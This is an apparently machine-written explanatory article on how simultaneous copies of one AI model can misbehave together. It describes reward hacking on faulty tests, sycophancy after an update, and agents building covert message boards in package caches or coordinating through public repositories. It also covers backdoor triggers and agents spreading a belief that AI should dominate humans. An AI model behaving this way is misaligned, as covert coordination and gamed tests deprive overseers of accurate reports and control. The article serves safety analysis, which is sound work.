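# Correlated misbehavior across simultaneous copies of one AI model

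## What it means for copies of a model to fail independently

Correlated misbehavior is the tendency of many running copies of one AI model to misbehave in the same period and from linked causes. A model is a large file of numbers fixed by training. The company that deploys it runs thousands of instances at once across many processors, and each instance is a copy. Every copy uses the same numbers but works on its own input. Any copy may occasionally do something its developer does not want, such as deleting a file it had no permission to touch or reporting that a test passed when it never ran the test. Whether these failures happen separately or at the same time depends on what the copies have in common.

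Copies of a model can differ in two ways, in their context and in their random sampling. The context consists of a copy's instructions, task, tools, files, messages and the record of its own earlier steps. Sampling is how the copy's text gets chosen. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each new token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies that start from identical contexts can therefore diverge at the first token where the draws differ, and one may finish the job properly while the other does not.

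The misbehavior rate is the share of runs, over a stated mix of contexts, in which a copy does a defined unwanted thing. A run is one copy's work on one task from start to finish. A rate such as "deletes files without permission in 0.1% of runs" means little unless the reader knows the mix, since the runs could be clean-up jobs on a crowded disk or requests for poems. A rate from a developer's test suite applies to the contexts in that suite.

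### One rate for each context

Each starting context c has its own misbehavior rate, p(c), which is the share of runs that would go wrong if an operator started many copies from exactly that context. The software draws each copy's tokens separately, so once c is fixed, one copy's outcome carries no information about another's. Statisticians call this conditional independence. If two copies start from c, the chance that both misbehave is p(c)², and for n copies the chance that all misbehave is p(c)ⁿ.

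The overall misbehavior rate is the average of p(c) over contexts, each weighted by how often it comes up. Call this average p̄. The whole arrangement is a mixture in two stages, in which the world deals a context and the copies then draw their outputs at whatever rate belongs to it. For two copies that receive the same context, the chance that both misbehave is the average of p(c)², and by the definition of variance

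average of p(c)² = p̄² + variance of p(c).

Multiplying the average failure rate by itself gives p̄², which understates the probability that two copies in the same context both fail. The difference is the variance of the rate across contexts, which is zero only when every context has the same rate. Otherwise, the copies' failures are correlated across contexts even though they are independent within each one.

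*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, gives the example of two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25. The coins don't affect each other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds, which raises the probability of a tail on the other from 0.50 to 0.52. For an observer who already knows the condition, the first toss gives no information about the second.

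A gap of one percentage point is negligible for two coins, but the shared condition matters more as the number of coins grows, because its effect doesn't average out as individual luck does. With ten coins, all ten land tails about 0.31% of the time under the shared condition, against 0.10% under independence. With a hundred coins, the expected number of tails is 50 in both cases. Independence keeps the count close to 50, with a standard deviation of 5, while the shared condition pushes it towards either 40 or 60, with a standard deviation of about 11.

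In a hypothetical example, one in every hundred tasks given to a coding agent is unsolvable because its tests contradict each other. Each copy of the agent rewrites the tests in half of its runs on unsolvable tasks and never on solvable ones, so its overall misbehavior rate is 0.5%. If an operator gives the same task to two copies, both rewrite the tests on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of tasks. Squaring the overall rate gives 0.0025%, which is too low by a factor of a hundred. Once one copy is known to have rewritten the tests, the chance that the other did too is 50%, even though the copies never communicated.

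The shared task produces this result. If the operator had drawn a separate task at random for each copy, the chance that both misbehave would be p̄², even though p(c) would vary just as much. Most real deployments lie between these cases. Two copies rarely have identical contexts, but they may share a feature that affects whether they misbehave, such as the same broken test file or the same line in their standing instructions. Multiplying average rates is therefore safe when the rate is the same in every context, or when the contexts of different copies have nothing relevant in common.

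Eckhardt and Lee studied separately written programs, so their version of p(c) is the proportion of programmers whose program fails on a given input. They proved that such programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for every input that occurs in practice, and they noted that people who use the independence calculation make this assumption without saying so. Their result also means that rare failures are not necessarily independent. A model with an average misbehavior rate of 0.5% might misbehave in 0.5% of runs in every context, or it might always misbehave in one context out of 200 and never in the others. Copies of the first model fail independently, while copies of the second, given the same context, either all misbehave or all behave. A test that runs each context once cannot distinguish the two models, because both will show a rate of about 0.5%.

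Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, state the same mixture for copies of a language model that read the same evidence. The chance that all n copies are wrong is the average of p(c)ⁿ, which is never less than p̄ⁿ. If p(c) is always 0 or 1, adding copies gives no protection, because the whole group fails exactly as often as a single copy. Switching off random sampling pushes a model towards this extreme, since the same context then tends to yield the same output.

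The correlation between models also depends on what is treated as random. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compares the errors of different models, and its definition of correlation averages over both training and test data. Copies of one model share the same completed training, so only their contexts and sampling draws are random. Any claim about how strongly copies are correlated therefore needs to specify which contexts it covers and how the copies share them.

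### Three questions behind one average rate

People who ask for a misbehavior rate usually want to know how many incidents to expect, whether there will be any, or how many will happen at once. The average rate, p̄, answers only the first question. The expected number of incidents in n runs is n × p̄ whether or not the runs fail independently, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

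Beaumaster and Schrater give a simple example in which two judgments are each wrong 20% of the time. The table compares independent errors with fully shared ones.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| At least one wrong | 36% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |

When two copies tend to make the same errors, it is less likely that exactly one is wrong and more likely that both are wrong or neither is. The same is true of a thousand copies. Correlation makes both periods without incidents and days with many incidents more likely, without changing the long-run total. An analyst who assumes independence will overstate the chance of at least one incident this month and understate the chance of fifty at once.

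If copies failed independently, a month of many runs without misbehavior would be strong evidence that the rate of misbehavior is low. It is weaker evidence if nearly all misbehavior occurs in a few contexts, because those contexts may not have come up that month.

Whether copies fail independently matters most when someone relies on one copy to catch another's errors. The usual calculation of a system's reliability multiplies the reliabilities of its parts, which assumes that they fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes this assumption as "routinely stated and rarely tested". In the paper's test of one model handing work to a second instance of itself, both instances failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed.

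### Where the concern came from

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone deployed a language model. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the system runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. The idea came from hardware, where spare components wear out at different times. It was appealing because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each version fails independently on one in ten thousand inputs, a majority will almost never fail on the same input.

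Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much voting helps when some inputs are harder than others. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000. Under that assumption, a vote among five versions of a program cut the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders of magnitude if the versions failed independently. Getting the probability below one in a billion took seventeen versions, rather than the five needed under independence.

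Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification, for a system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and checked the outputs against a program they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet more than one program failed on 1,255 test cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 cases in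 which more than one failed.

The faults behind these coincidences were mostly ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, which is the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's varying rate. They cautioned that their result concerned one application and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and that it did not show that voting among versions is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

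Copies of one model are in a worse position than those 27 programs. Two programs by different people may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Two copies of one model that receive the same contexts can't do better than independence predicts, because they have the same p(c) for every context. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model and found that developing the versions by different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure, but this remedy isn't available to copies of one model. Butler and Finelli warned in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence when failures are extremely infrequent, which applies to any very rare misbehavior.

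*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which society could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which puts more systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and these fail in turn. The scenario concerns automation in general and makes no claim about copies of one model, and Christiano did not assign it a probability. Each failure changes the contexts of the systems that have not yet failed and so raises their failure rates. The mixture formula above omits this effect because it takes the starting contexts as given. Misbehavior can spread between copies in this way through a message or a shared file, and the resulting dependence can exceed anything their starting contexts would explain.

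Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, listed correlated failures among the risks of running many agents on a common foundation, and left open how to evaluate robustness against them. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argued that because few organizations can afford to train a leading model, many agents will probably run on a few similar models and inherit the same weaknesses, security holes and biases. They also observed that a system can work as intended when evaluated alone and still contribute to serious harm as part of a network. Neither survey measured these failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, still described the empirical evidence for them in deployed systems as limited, but warned that the risk may grow as systems of many agents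 become more common.

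## Listing the causes that copies share

To find out how far copies depart from independence, an analyst has to start by listing every item that more than one copy uses. The analyst then identifies which items could act as triggers and records how many copies each item could reach and how quickly. A trigger is a feature of the context that sharply raises the misbehavior rate of any copy that encounters it. A trigger or change that reaches many copies without any contact between them is a common cause.

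### A procedure from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers already have a procedure for listing shared causes, because reactor protection systems often run identical software on several parallel channels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), gives two conditions for a common-cause failure: several channels must contain the same fault, and a single event must activate it in all of them. For copies of a model, the fault lies in the weights (the numbers fixed by training), and the activating event reaches each copy through its context.

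The engineers divide the plant's control system into blocks, then list the faults each block might contain and the conditions that might trigger them. They make a table of faults against triggers and mark the pairs that would cause a failure. A second table shows which blocks each failure would affect. The first pass can be coarse, and the engineers can add detail only where it fails to rule out blocks failing together.

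The entries have to be specific. The IAEA's example is that "manufacturing" is too vague to count as a fault, whereas an engineer can check which blocks went through a particular manufacturing procedure. "The system prompt" is also too vague, because the standing instructions that an operator places at the start of every copy's context may run to thousands of words. An analyst can test an entry that names one sentence in the prompt.

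The table shows what a first list might look like for a hypothetical coding service that runs 2,000 copies.

| Shared item | Possible trigger | Copies in reach | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A date or phrase tied to a bad habit | 2,000 | As soon as the date or phrase appears |
| System prompt | A new sentence about how the service accepts work | 2,000 | As copies start new tasks |
| Task batch | A faulty test in the template behind 500 tasks | 500 | Over the hours the batch runs |
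| Code repository | A bad line in a notes file that copies open first | 800 | As copies start new tasks |
| Documentation page | Advice to skip a safety check | Up to 300 | Over days, as copies look it up |

The list should also estimate how long the operator would take to notice and reverse each failure. The IAEA counts failures as concurrent when the interval between them is too short for repair. By that standard, copies that fail one after another over three days have failed concurrently if nobody could have stepped in before the last one. The delay depends partly on how visible the misbehavior is. An offensive public post may draw complaints within hours, while a rewritten test can sit unnoticed in a codebase for weeks.

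### Weights and training

Every copy loads the same weights, which determine p(c), the misbehavior rate in each context. Any habit learned in training is therefore present in every copy from the start. Suppose a developer rewarded a coding model for passing tests, and some of those tests could easily be passed without solving the task. Training would then strengthen a habit of gaming tests. The habit would not show on tasks with sound tests, but it would raise every copy's misbehavior rate on tasks where a test is wrong.

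Shared habits of this kind can be hard to recognize from their results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared faulty programs written by several models. Some programs failed on different inputs and looked unrelated, but when the researchers read the code, they found the same underlying mistake in many of them. Someone who sorts incidents by symptoms could therefore count one shared weakness as several. The faults also clustered by model. Of 34 solutions in one group, 11 came from a single model and 6 from another.

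Two copies with similar but not identical contexts can also fail in the same way, because a model's failures can cover a whole region of similar prompts. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found such regions in some of the models they mapped in *Manifold of Failure*.

The weights stay the same between updates, so they can't explain why many copies fail on a Tuesday when none failed on the Monday before. The timing has to come from a trigger, and one possible trigger that is easy to forget is the date. The IAEA lists special calendar dates, such as 29 February, among the events that activate latent software faults. Many operators put the current date in the system prompt, so a behavior tied to a date could appear in every new conversation from midnight.

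### Updates and system prompts

The IAEA names human actions as one of the most important triggers of common-cause failures across industries. For an AI model, replacing the weights and editing the system prompt have the widest reach. Either one changes p(c) for many contexts at once, and every conversation that starts afterwards runs on the new version. If the change is bad, the number of incidents jumps at the release, or climbs over the course of a gradual release, and drops when the company reverses the change.

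In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, receives ratings for them, and shifts towards the kind that rate highly. The update had added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new rating and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy.

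OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours. All users therefore had the faulty version from Friday until at least Sunday night, and a shrinking share had it until about Tuesday. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The episode shows how many people one update can reach, but the failure rate is unknown because OpenAI did not say how many conversations went wrong.

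OpenAI had tested the changes to GPT-4o separately, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. A list of shared causes with one entry for each change would have missed this fault, because it came from their combination. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so there was an opportunity for this kind of fault every couple of months.

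xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, failed in July 2025 after a change to its instructions. xAI's statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), dates the change to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to software that feeds the chatbot had brought back a set of discarded instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human. Grok went on to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks. xAI staff noticed on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

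One change to a model's instructions can affect its copies unequally. xAI said the instructions it blamed for Grok's offensive replies had led the model to reinforce whatever earlier posts in the same thread contained, including hate speech. A copy in an extremist thread would have had far more hate speech to reinforce than a copy answering a question about football. This doesn't explain every case, since Engadget noted that some of the offensive replies came without prompting.

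xAI identified the lines through ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behavior changes. The company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. It is true that the change left the weights alone, but the instructions could only do damage because of how those weights responded to them. The date of the cause is less certain than xAI's account suggests. As Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. When two changes come within days of each other, the timing of the incidents can't separate them, and outsiders have only xAI's word for the result of its ablations.

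Instructions can also make misbehavior more common without mentioning anything objectionable. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to fool the test could pass it. The rules forbade such code. Agents that could not see any teammates' work broke the rule in 4 of 68 cases. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, they broke it in 30 of 68. A reviewer looking for dangerous instructions would probably have approved that sentence.

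### Batches of similar tasks

Operators often hand out work in batches, such as a thousand bug reports from one project or an evaluation with hundreds of problems from the same source. If the source contains a defect, every copy that works on the batch encounters it. Suppose an engineer writes a test template with a contradictory requirement and uses it to generate 500 tasks. Each copy tries honest solutions, sees them fail, and must then choose between reporting the problem and cheating, so the rate of misbehavior rises across all the copies at once.

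How much the rate rises depends on the kind of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured reward hacking (earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading) on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Judges found it in 82.5% of decisions on tasks where the training and test data overlapped, and in 16.3% where the data contained no pattern to learn. Part of that gap comes from the definition, because agents on the patternless tasks often read the hidden answers, but the judges counted this as reward hacking only if the submitted solution used them. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking far more common on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones in every model tested, although only 9 of its 154 problems were ambiguous.

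A batch of tasks produces a burst of incidents that ends when the batch is finished. In the previous section's example, a coding agent cheats in half its runs on unsolvable tasks, which make up 1% of all its tasks. At 10,000 runs a day, it cheats in 1,500 runs over a 30-day month. If the unsolvable tasks arrive evenly, the operator sees about 50 cases a day. If they all come from one bad template that runs on a single day, the operator sees 1,500 cases that day and none on the other 29. The monthly rate is 0.5% in both cases.

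The burst of cheating may come some time after the batch starts. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked a pattern in a model's internal activity that indicates a task is going badly. In 85% of cheating runs, this signal was higher in the three turns before the cheat than ten to twenty turns earlier. When one cheating run and one honest run are picked at random, the cheating run shows the larger rise 77% of the time. Copies that start a batch of impossible tasks together would therefore tend to cheat after a period of failed attempts, and an operator who checked only the first hour could miss the cheating. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also involved impossible tasks, from an evaluation called ExploitGym.

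Causes from different layers can multiply each other's effect. Vaid's sentence about accepted work matters only to copies that face a faulty test. If 20 copies in a service of 2,000 happen to face one, Vaid's rates imply that about 1 copy will cheat without the sentence and 9 with it. If a bad batch gives 500 copies a faulty test, about 29 are expected to cheat without the sentence and 221 with it. These rates come from one model on one kind of problem, but they show why the list should include pairs of causes. The system prompt and the task template may belong to different teams, and neither team would see the full risk from its own records.

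### Shared surroundings

Copies also share things outside the model. They read the same files, download the same software and visit the same websites. Text from any of these enters a copy's context and can change what the copy does next. The IAEA warned that engineers often overlook small devices with embedded software as sources of common-cause failure because the devices are simple. A short notes file in a code repository is easy to overlook for the same reason.

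Many repositories, where projects store their code, contain a file that tells coding agents how to work there. If someone adds a line saying that a certain security check is broken and agents should bypass it, each copy that starts a task in the repository reads the line as guidance and becomes more likely to bypass the check. Incidents rise as copies begin new tasks, much as they would after an edit to the system prompt. But anyone with permission to change the repository can change the file, and the edit won't appear in the AI company's release records.

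Package stores, from which copies download ready-made software, affect copies more selectively, because a change to a package reaches only those whose tasks require it. Even if it contains no bad advice, a broken package may make hundreds of unrelated tasks impossible on the same afternoon. The result is equivalent to a bad batch of tasks, even though the tasks looked sound when the operator sent them out.

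Copies read a web page at different times. If each running copy has a 5% chance of opening a page in any given hour, 5% of copies have read it after one hour, 40% after ten hours and 71% after a day. Misbehavior caused by the page therefore rises slowly, with no obvious starting point. These figures assume that copies run for a day and keep what they have read in their contexts. If each copy runs for an hour and then starts afresh, the share that has read the page never passes about 5%. The list should therefore include the length of a run as well as the number of copies.

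When the harmful text comes from another copy, misbehavior is spreading from copy to copy, and each incident can lead to more. By contrast, harmful text on a page that nobody updates can affect only the copies that open it.

### Misalignment that depends on context

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argued that shared contexts should change how people think about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. Many accounts of catastrophic risk concern a model that secretly holds one unwanted goal in every context. Anderson argued that a model that goes wrong only in certain contexts offers no reassurance if many copies can enter those contexts together, because the reassurance depends on most copies behaving well at any given time.

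A model might pursue an unwanted goal if and only if it encounters a particular feature. If that feature appears independently in one of every thousand tasks, about two of 2,000 copies will be misbehaving at any time, and the probability that 20 or more misbehave at once is less than one in a trillion. If the feature instead appears on one day in a thousand, in a file that all the copies read, the average misbehavior rate is still 0.1%, but all 2,000 copies pursue the unwanted goal on the same day. On that day, the operator faces much the same situation as if the model had the goal in every context.

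Anderson uses the term "environment-agent spread" for spread through shared files and websites. His main example is an AI company's monorepo, a single repository that holds most of its code and in which many of its agents work. The harmful feature might be a backdoor trigger, a cue that training has tied to hidden behavior, or an idea that happens to affect the model strongly. He also describes spread through messages between agents. In both cases he expects "sudden turns" by large groups of agents that had no common goal beforehand.

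Some safety cases, the structured arguments that companies use to justify running a system, rely on evidence that current models lack stable goals across contexts. Anderson argues that such evidence does not rule out correlated misbehavior, because the copies need to share a context only while the failure lasts. He considers these failures less dangerous than a group of agents that plan together and wait for a signal. He also thinks that AI companies, including Anthropic, underestimate these failures, though he finds Anthropic's August 2026 risk report otherwise thoughtful.

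Anderson has less evidence that shared surroundings cause correlated misbehavior than that messages do. He infers from the Hugging Face attack that misalignment can be highly correlated, but the agents in that attack were also communicating, so it can't show how strongly they would have been correlated through their surroundings alone. He gives no case in which a file or web page alone made many copies misbehave. He acknowledges that his claims about the attack are somewhat speculative, and that different explanations for such failures would imply different amounts of correlation. His argument holds whenever a strong trigger is somewhere many copies will read it, but nobody has established how common such triggers are.

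### Why a shared weakness may stay scattered

Copies of a model receive more varied inputs than the channels of a reactor protection system, which all monitor the same reactor. One copy may be halfway through a tax calculation while another drafts a letter with different tools and a different record of earlier steps. The IAEA regards this kind of variety as a defense. A control system that has passed its tests will probably fail only on a history of inputs that nobody has tried, so channels with different histories are less likely to fail at the same time. For the same reason, the IAEA recommends procedures that forbid changing settings in several channels at once.

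Even copies that meet the trigger may not misbehave. Faulty software fails every time the right conditions occur, but a copy may act differently because of random sampling. In Vaid's experiment, 38 of the 68 agents that had both the faulty test and the extra sentence still followed the rule. In *Breaking Bad*, 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the internal signal level at which other runs cheated. The researchers concluded that the signal reflects a pressure that makes cheating more likely but has no fixed threshold. The weights also matter, since Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case Vaid tested.

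Random sampling makes a joint failure smaller but does not prevent it. If 1,000 copies encounter a trigger that makes each misbehave 44% of the time, about 440 will misbehave. Differences in task and history can do more, because they may keep most copies from encountering the trigger at all. They help a great deal when the trigger is a rare phrase in users' questions, but very little when it is a line in a shared system prompt.

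An analyst should therefore replace the number of copies that could meet each trigger with the number likely to meet it before the operator can react. Some entries will shrink to a handful of copies, and the analyst can remove an entry if the design keeps its trigger from reaching many copies. The IAEA's example is an operating system that runs the same sequence of steps whatever happens in the plant, so an emergency is extremely unlikely to activate a hidden fault in it. A language model has no comparable barrier between its instructions and inputs, since both are text in one context. The IAEA also accepts that nobody can prove a list of faults and triggers complete, because failures frequently come from unanticipated conditions.

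## Finding the ways one copy can influence another

Copies that share no trigger can still fail together if text written by one, such as a message recommending a shortcut, ends up in another's context. Misbehavior can spread this way only through a channel, a place where one copy can write and another will later read.

The analyst can start with the list of shared items and check whether copies can write to each one as well as read it. A system prompt that only engineers can edit may be a common cause but isn't a channel, whereas a notes file that copies can edit may be both.

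### Where the channels are

Direct messages are the easiest channel to find, because someone had to build the messaging tool. Shared files are harder, because a copy may write in one for its own use. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes training runs in which agents left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test some system. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that other agents were present and that they could collaborate through the same service. In the report's made-up example, an agent puts the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another into a web address on a shared index page, which an analyst who looked only for messaging tools would miss.

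Caches, which keep recently used material for quick reuse, can also carry information. The agents in the attack downloaded software through one package service, whose cache showed what other agents had fetched. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents could notice one another this way before any of them tried to communicate. It found that the agents then built a message board by creating directories in the cache, which required only the permissions needed to install a package.

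A different kind of cache holds the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) describes systems in which an agent sends this whole cache along with a short visible message. A log of the visible messages would omit most of what the agent sent.

Copies can influence each other through public code repositories, which are outside the operator's systems. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used these repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A repository remains after the run that wrote to it ends, so the copies don't have to be running at the same time.

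Some outputs reach other copies only through training. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that an agent could inherit misaligned behavior from data as innocuous as number sequences. If a developer trained the next version of a model on text from a few misbehaving copies, every copy of that version might misbehave in the same way. The size of this risk is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of add-on weights instead of the whole model. It also found that the effect often vanished when the test context differed from the training context, although a strong enough signal could survive the change.

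An analyst can test a suspected channel by having one copy write a unique, harmless phrase and then searching the other copies' contexts for it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) recommends keeping a permanent record of each message's original source, how it arrived and which agents later used it. The record also has to cover quotations and summaries of the message, since a summary can persuade an agent that never saw the original.

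A copy can receive a message without changing its behavior. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents' written justifications grew more similar to those of biased agents as the number of biased agents rose, but their positions still varied. Someone who read only the text would have overestimated the agreement. Selection can also make influence look stronger than it is. Anderson points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A fair test is to run the same tasks with the channel open and with it closed, assigning copies to each condition at random.

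### When an outbreak dies out

Suppose that each misbehaving copy converts R others on average, meaning that R others misbehave that otherwise would not have. One starting case leads to R more cases, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the starting case, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

With R = 0.5, one starting case leads to 2 cases in total. With R = 0.9 it leads to 10, and with R = 0.99 to 100. A small increase in R, perhaps from one more shared file, therefore adds far more cases when R is already close to 1. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak can grow until few copies are left to convert.

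Individual outbreaks vary widely around these averages. If the number of copies each case converts follows a Poisson distribution, 41% of outbreaks at R = 0.9 never spread past the starting case, yet the standard deviation of the total number of cases is 30. Even at R = 1.5, about 42% of outbreaks die out by chance. An operator who has seen a few small clusters therefore can't rule out a large one.

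Spread also raises the average misbehavior rate, whereas sharing a context between copies only clusters the incidents. If isolated copies misbehave in 0.2% of runs and R is 0.6, connected copies misbehave in about 0.5%, because each starting case leads to another 1.5 on average. A test suite that runs every copy alone would measure only the 0.2%. Running the copies with the channel open and with it closed gives a rough estimate of R, which is 1 minus the ratio of the isolated rate to the connected rate.

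The formula assumes a large population, in which nearly every copy that receives a message is still unconverted. This stops being true as an outbreak grows, because more and more messages reach copies that have already converted. If 2,000 copies mix at random and R starts at 1.5, a large outbreak typically ends with about 58% of them converted.

Copies in different positions may also have very different values of R. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) planted a bias in some members of small groups of agents. When the central agent was biased, the others' decisions diverged by about 27%. Biasing one, two or three of the outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final decision, but biasing all four made it diverge by about 13.5%.

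The formula also assumes that conversions don't depend on one another. That assumption fails if a copy that wouldn't misbehave with one misbehaving neighbor would do so with ten.

### Following the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly copies of a model follow one another. The researchers gave each of 50 copies one of two opinions. At each step, a program picked a copy at random, showed it a list of the other copies' names and opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The copies saw no arguments and had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from gun control to cats and dogs.

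Let m be the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that for almost all models and opinions, the probability that a copy chooses A closely follows

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the copy follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A.

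With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a copy chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 95% of the group supports B. A group that starts out almost unanimous for B therefore tends to stay there, even though every member leans towards A. Below a tipping point of about 72% support for B, the group drifts back to A, and above it the group settles on B. A group can get stuck on B in this way only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning towards A is weak enough, which for β = 2 means h below about 0.27.

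More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Outcomes depended on the subject as well as the model. Copies of Gemma that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification, but when 90% started with biological sex classification, nearly every run ended with that position. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the copies returned to renewable energy from every starting point.

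The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. 35 of these agents pushed the 50 copies of Gemma towards biological sex classification, and the copies kept that position after the agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. In some cases, stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough to change its opinion permanently.

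A single dissenter in such a group converts almost nobody, but a bad update or a faulty batch of tasks could turn most of the copies at once and push the group past its tipping point. The misbehavior might then continue after the operator had removed the cause. An analyst who estimated R from isolated incidents would miss this risk, because they would expect every outbreak to fade. Applying these results to misbehavior extrapolates from opinions to conduct. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opinion it would not have reached from an even split, and none of their agents did anything harmful.

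### Ideas that agents pass on

Research on self-replicating prompts goes back at least to Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024). In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary persuasion, in which an agent adopts an idea or goal from a message and then tries to persuade others. They used a language model to write candidate instructions for a starting agent, kept those that spread best, and had the model revise them over many rounds.

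Their first experiment put six agents on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One began with the planted belief and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if it was clearly arguing for the belief in its memory file at the end. Some beliefs were benign, such as a devotion to whales, and others harmful, such as the view that AI systems should dominate humans. The harmful view spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign beliefs spread more easily. Beliefs spread much less when the starting agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the idea on to the rest.

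The converted agents rarely did serious damage. Copies of Gemini 3 Flash that had adopted the harmful view went as far as sending a command to the cloud system's internal address in one of 20 trials. More often, they wrote scripts to preserve the view or discussed how to deal with colleagues who had not adopted it.

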